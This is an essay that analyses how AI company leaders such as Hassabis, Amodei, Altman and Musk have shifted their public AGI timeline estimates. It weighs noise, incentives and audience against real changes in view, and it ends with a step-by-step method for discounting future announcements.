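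| Anthropic | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | As in October 2024 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | By early 2028 | "Nobel-level" research in several fields |
| Amodei | June 2026 | Mid-2027 to mid-2028, if trends hold | As in October 2024 |
| Altman | 2025 | By January 2029 | AGI, without a definition |
| Altman | Late 2025 | Already slipping past | AGI, which he called under-defined |
| Musk | 2024 | End of 2025 | AI smarter than any one person |
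| Musk | 2026 | End of 2026 or 2027 | AI smarter than the smartest people |

Amodei's date seems to have slipped, but the amount depends on the starting point. The middle of the forecast moved eleven months later in the fifteen months between Anthropic's official expectation of March 2025 and his essay of June 2026. It moved less than five months later in the seventeen months between his own remark of January 2025 and the same essay. His slip rate is between 0.3 and 0.8, which is too wide a range to correct his forecasts with.

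At Davos in 2026, the moderator asked Amodei whether he stood by his estimate of 2026 or 2027. Amodei softened it without naming a new date, replying that he did not think it would turn out to be "that far off", that it could easily take a few years, and that it was very hard to see it taking longer. Reports of the event made him sound more certain. Kahn reported him as saying that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, but in the transcript he says that "we might be" six to twelve months from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do. Anyone who compared Kahn's report with an earlier transcript would mistake the reporter's wording for a change in Amodei's view.

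Altman has stopped giving dated estimates. In 2025 TIME reported that he expected AGI within Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Late that year he told Kantrowitz that the term "AGI" was under-defined and that he wished everyone could agree that we had "sort of whooshed by" it. Readers can't calculate how much his estimate changed, because the second statement gives no date.

Musk gives dates, but they keep moving later. In 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports that he said repeatedly in 2026 that AI would overtake the smartest humans that year or the next. His date moved one or two years later in about two years, so it is about as uninformative as his dates for self-driving cars.

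### What counts as AGI

Several people said in 2026 that AGI had already arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on 3 September that humanity had entered the AGI era. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was asked how many years away AGI was and said he thought it was now, but that there was zero chance of thousands of AI agents building a company like Nvidia by themselves. In October Hassabis still put AGI two to three years away. 程 lists all three remarks, which are compatible if the speakers mean different things by AGI.

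OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is still March 2028, which suggests a weak definition of AGI. If AGI means a system that can do nearly all cognitive work, a company that already had one would not need another eighteen months to automate its researchers.

Hassabis has objected to loose definitions of AGI. When Kantrowitz asked him about Altman's "whooshed by" remark, he answered "absolutely not" and said that AGI should not become a marketing term. In the Einstein test he proposed at the Indian summit, a lab would train an AI on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*). 程 describes a version in which the cutoff is 1901 and the AI would have to match Einstein's papers of 1905. Either version would produce a definite result that outsiders could grade, although a lab would have to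 train a large model on old texts alone.

Hassabis's own wording has also changed a little. In January 2025 he used AGI to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the ability to invent a game like Go or a theory like relativity. In the Davos interview he added physical intelligence, of the kind elite athletes have, and said that robots were far from it. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, his July 2026 essay, again describes AGI in terms of cognitive capabilities, as he did in October.

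The longest estimate of 2026 was thus the one that explicitly included physical abilities. If including them explains the gap between his two Davos answers, that gap was not noise, and the interview is the wrong baseline for the calculation above. The cognitive estimate from the debate was the end of 2030, so the October estimate was 1.7 years earlier. Estimating the noise from the February pair alone gives about one year, which makes the weight 0.47 and the likely honest change about ten months, somewhat less than the fourteen months found earlier but in the same direction.

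His definition of AGI also limits which news should change his estimate. He told Kantrowitz that solving existing conjectures, however many, was far from what he meant, because AGI would have to come up with the breakthrough conjecture itself. By that standard, the year's mathematical proofs should have shortened his timeline only a little. At Stanford in May he gave other reasons, saying that agents had become really useful and that several things he had expected later were already coming together.

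### New motives and different audiences

A leader may also change an estimate because a different date has become useful. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that some of his peers were "way too certain" and that their messages might be partly meant to raise money. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises a book by the journalist Kevin Roose that attributes Altman's success to his ability to sell anything to anyone. Many former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things. OpenAI is now preparing to sell shares to the public, and buyers will pay more for a company that seems close to AGI. Companies competing for researchers also have a reason to sound close to AGI.

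Leaders who want regulation have another reason to name early dates. Hassabis's July essay, which says that AGI is "probably only a few short years away", also argues for a new body to oversee the most advanced AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Amodei, too, wants binding rules, with an agency that could block unsafe models. A distant date would make either proposal less urgent. But in the October Wall Street Journal profile in which he gave his nearest date, Hassabis said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", so lobbying for quick rules is a poor explanation of that revision.

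His change of job is a more plausible explanation for the revision. In a reorganisation shortly before the profile, Hassabis became Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chairman, and handed over daily management. He may now have more freedom to say what he thinks, or less reason to avoid dates that his teams would have to meet. Because the revision and the new job came within weeks of each other, a reader cannot tell from one statement whether the job change caused the revision. If he gives his estimate again a year from now in the same job, readers will be able to compare two statements made in the same role.

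A forecaster's language can also depend on the audience. In May, Demis Hassabis closed a Google conference by saying that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity", the point at which AI transforms civilisation. He told Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that he had chosen his words to make governments and others feel more urgency. In the same interview he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, with 2029 now a possibility, so his estimate had moved by perhaps a few months even though his rhetoric had changed a lot.

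### Four leaders, fewer than four signals

These men also listen to one another. They share stages, interviewers ask each of them about the others' dates, and they all see the same benchmark results. If four revisions have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them removes as much noise as

4 / (1 + 3ρ)

independent revisions would. With a correlation of 0.5, four leaders count as 1.6. The correlation is an assumption, but it is unlikely to be near zero. When the four agree, the agreement partly reflects shared evidence, shared incentives and the pull of a number that everyone has already heard.

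Disagreement about the direction of revisions is more useful. In March 2025, Hassabis pushed his estimated date for AGI later by years, while Anthropic was telling the White House to expect powerful AI by late 2026 or 2027. At least one of them was responding to something other than news available to both.

### What the leaders can see

The best reason to listen to leaders of AI companies is that they see models before anyone else does, and their judgment has been right at least once. Early in 2025, many outsiders thought that progress was running out. Hassabis later said that DeepMind had never doubted it would continue, and by 2026 the worry about a plateau had mostly gone. Yet despite this private confidence, he moved his AGI estimate later in March 2025, in the middle of the doubts, from "three to five" years to "five to ten".

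The advantage is also short-lived. Hassabis told the students at Stanford that everyone can use nearly what the leading labs have after "a delay of just a few months". Government checks have lengthened the delay a little. Axios reports that an export-control order froze Anthropic's strongest models for two and a half weeks of negotiation in 2026, and that OpenAI at first restricted GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. If a leader sees each model four months early, his revision anticipates the one outsiders will make when the model comes out. After four months they can look at the model instead, so an old revision that nobody has since confirmed is less informative than a recent one.

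If private knowledge mattered a great deal, leaders would regularly revise their estimates before independent forecasters did. No published study seems to have tested this, and there are too few revisions on record to settle it. In March 2025 Hassabis moved his estimate later, and the AI Futures Project did the same only around the end of that year. In January 2026 he told the Davos audience that his timeline had not changed, while independent forecasters were starting to shorten theirs. He first gave a clearly earlier date in May, a month after the AI Futures Project did. Each of his statements has a year and a half of noise, so being first once and second once is what chance would produce.

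### Estimates that cost the speaker something

An estimate deserves more weight when the speaker would have preferred to give a different one, as with an analyst's "sell" rating. By that test, an early date from Hassabis ought to carry more weight than one from Musk. TIME called Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years "rather pessimistic" by the industry's standards. He has spent years criticising hype, and told the Stanford audience that he would rather have built AGI slowly, in a shared research centre like the physics laboratory CERN, even if it arrived ten years later. Of the ten estimates in the table, only the last lies wholly within three years.

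Two facts weaken this argument. Hassabis gave nearly the same dates in January 2025 and dropped them within two months, so naming an early date cannot hurt him much. His later dates were also convenient, because they made OpenAI's claims look like salesmanship when many people thought Google was behind. The bias that makes his early dates surprising may therefore be smaller than his reputation suggests.

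Amodei appeared to put more at stake on 12 September 2026, when he called for AI companies to slow down. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes his three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian countries. A chief executive who slows his own company gives up money and perhaps its lead, so he would hardly do it if he thought powerful AI was decades away. But each company loses much less if the limit also binds its rivals, and Amodei gives up almost nothing until somebody adopts his proposal. The essay is decent evidence that he thinks powerful AI is near, but weak evidence about whether he expects it in 2027 or 2029.

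It also makes any later dates from Amodei harder to interpret. Unlike the AI Futures Project, the company leaders do not say whether their dates assume that nobody slows down deliberately. If he says "2029" next year, readers will have to ask whether he expects slower technical progress or a deliberate slowdown.

His most useful revision so far is probably the one he made quietly in June 2026. He estimated that powerful AI would arrive later than his company had told the American government to expect, although no journalist was pressing him to change his estimate.

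### Targets, spending and staff

Hassabis suggested another check in the Davos interview. Asked about the joke that nobody who sells advertising can be close to AGI, he called selling ads one of the "tells", since a company that expected AGI soon would hardly bother with them. But ads are weaker evidence than he suggested, because developing AGI is expensive and a company that expects it in three years still has to pay for those years. Kantrowitz also said he had read that Google told advertisers it would put ads in its Gemini assistant in 2026, and Hassabis replied that there were no current plans.

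Spending on data centres is a larger commitment, but it is consistent with many timelines because companies can use the computers to earn money from ordinary products. Hassabis described his job as making sure that Google wins whether or not the AI bubble bursts. A company with that aim will build many data centres even if its leader thinks AGI is ten years away, so its budget cannot confirm a forecast of 2029.

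Teams organise their work around internal targets, which makes those targets a better guide to what a company expects than its leaders' public statements. OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028 has not changed since October 2025, while its leaders have gone from saying "within this presidential term" to describing an era that has already begun. A delay to the target would be informative unless a deliberate pause caused it.

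Staff surveys are less noisy than a single spokesman's estimates because they average many answers. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, found that 91% of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups, polled in August, mostly agreed about what AI could already do, so their disagreement was about its future.

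The survey supports Amodei less than it might appear to. Predicting one Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is a much weaker claim than predicting a system that outdoes Nobel winners across most fields by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic's staff also chose to work there, and many of them presumably own shares in it. The first survey shows only their estimates at one time, which include their bias. Asking the same question again later would show how the estimates had changed, and most of the employees' optimism would cancel out, as long as the company had not meanwhile hired many people with different views.

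### The case for ignoring these revisions

A sceptic can make a strong case from Hassabis's own numbers that his view never changed. His ten estimates average early 2031, with a standard deviation of about a year and a half, the same as the noise estimated from the two pairs of statements made days apart. Someone who believed throughout that AGI would come around 2030 or 2031, and who spoke loosely, would have produced a similar record. In April 2026, on the 20VC podcast episode *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), Hassabis said that his timeline had not really changed, because his co-founder Shane Legg had predicted in about 2010 that AGI would take twenty years. In June 2025, between two statements of "five to ten years", Fortune (2025) quoted him as expecting a golden age that begins in 2030.

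The sceptic can add that outsiders have better sources than the leaders. Independent forecasters publish their definitions, ranges and reasons, and their revisions already reflect most of what the leaders know. The public hears the leaders' dates from journalists, who report changes and often pick the most striking earlier date to compare them with. On this view, the October "cut" was a loose remark at the early end of his usual range.

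The order of the estimates is the best evidence that the changes are more than noise. Noise alone should put the estimates in random order, but the eight from 2026 fell almost steadily. If those eight were shuffled, an order at least this close to a steady fall would come up about one time in sixty. This counts "within five years" as five years. Counting it as two and a half years makes the figure about one in seven, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Independent forecasters' estimates also moved in the same direction.

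A return to the old date doesn't mean that nothing happened, either. In January 2025 Hassabis expected AGI in about four years. If his date had rolled forward like Musk's, he would still have said "three to five years" in October 2026, but he said two to three. His date slipped by three months over those twenty-one months, a slip rate of 0.14. His expected wait therefore shrank almost as fast as time passed, which has never happened with Musk's forecasts.

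The sceptic is right about any single statement. A remark with a year and a half of noise should change a reader's estimate by a few months at most, and the word "cut" in a journalist's report should not change it at all. The sceptic's case is weaker against a long series of forecasts from someone who states a number each time. The sceptic is still right about Musk, who always says "next year", and Altman, who has stopped giving dates.

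### A procedure for the next announcement

When a leader's new date makes the news, a reader can take these steps.

1. Find the speaker's own words and the day on which he said them. If only a paraphrase is available, treat the date as uncertain by at least a year.
2. Turn both ends of the range into calendar dates, counting from that day.
3. Check what had to arrive, and whether the speaker assumed that companies would slow down. If either has changed, compare the new statement only with older ones that match it.
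4. Compare the new date with the average of his statements from the previous year or so, and subtract the slippage that is normal for him. For Musk this removes everything.
5. Ask what has changed for him lately, such as a share sale, a new job or a campaign for regulation. Cut the revision further if it suits him, and cut it less if it embarrasses him.
6. Multiply what remains by about 0.4 if the comparison spans most of a year and by about 0.2 if it spans a few months. Use smaller numbers for a speaker looser than Hassabis.
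7. Leave out whatever independent forecasters have already taken into account, which will usually be most of it. If several leaders moved in the same month, treat them as one or two people.
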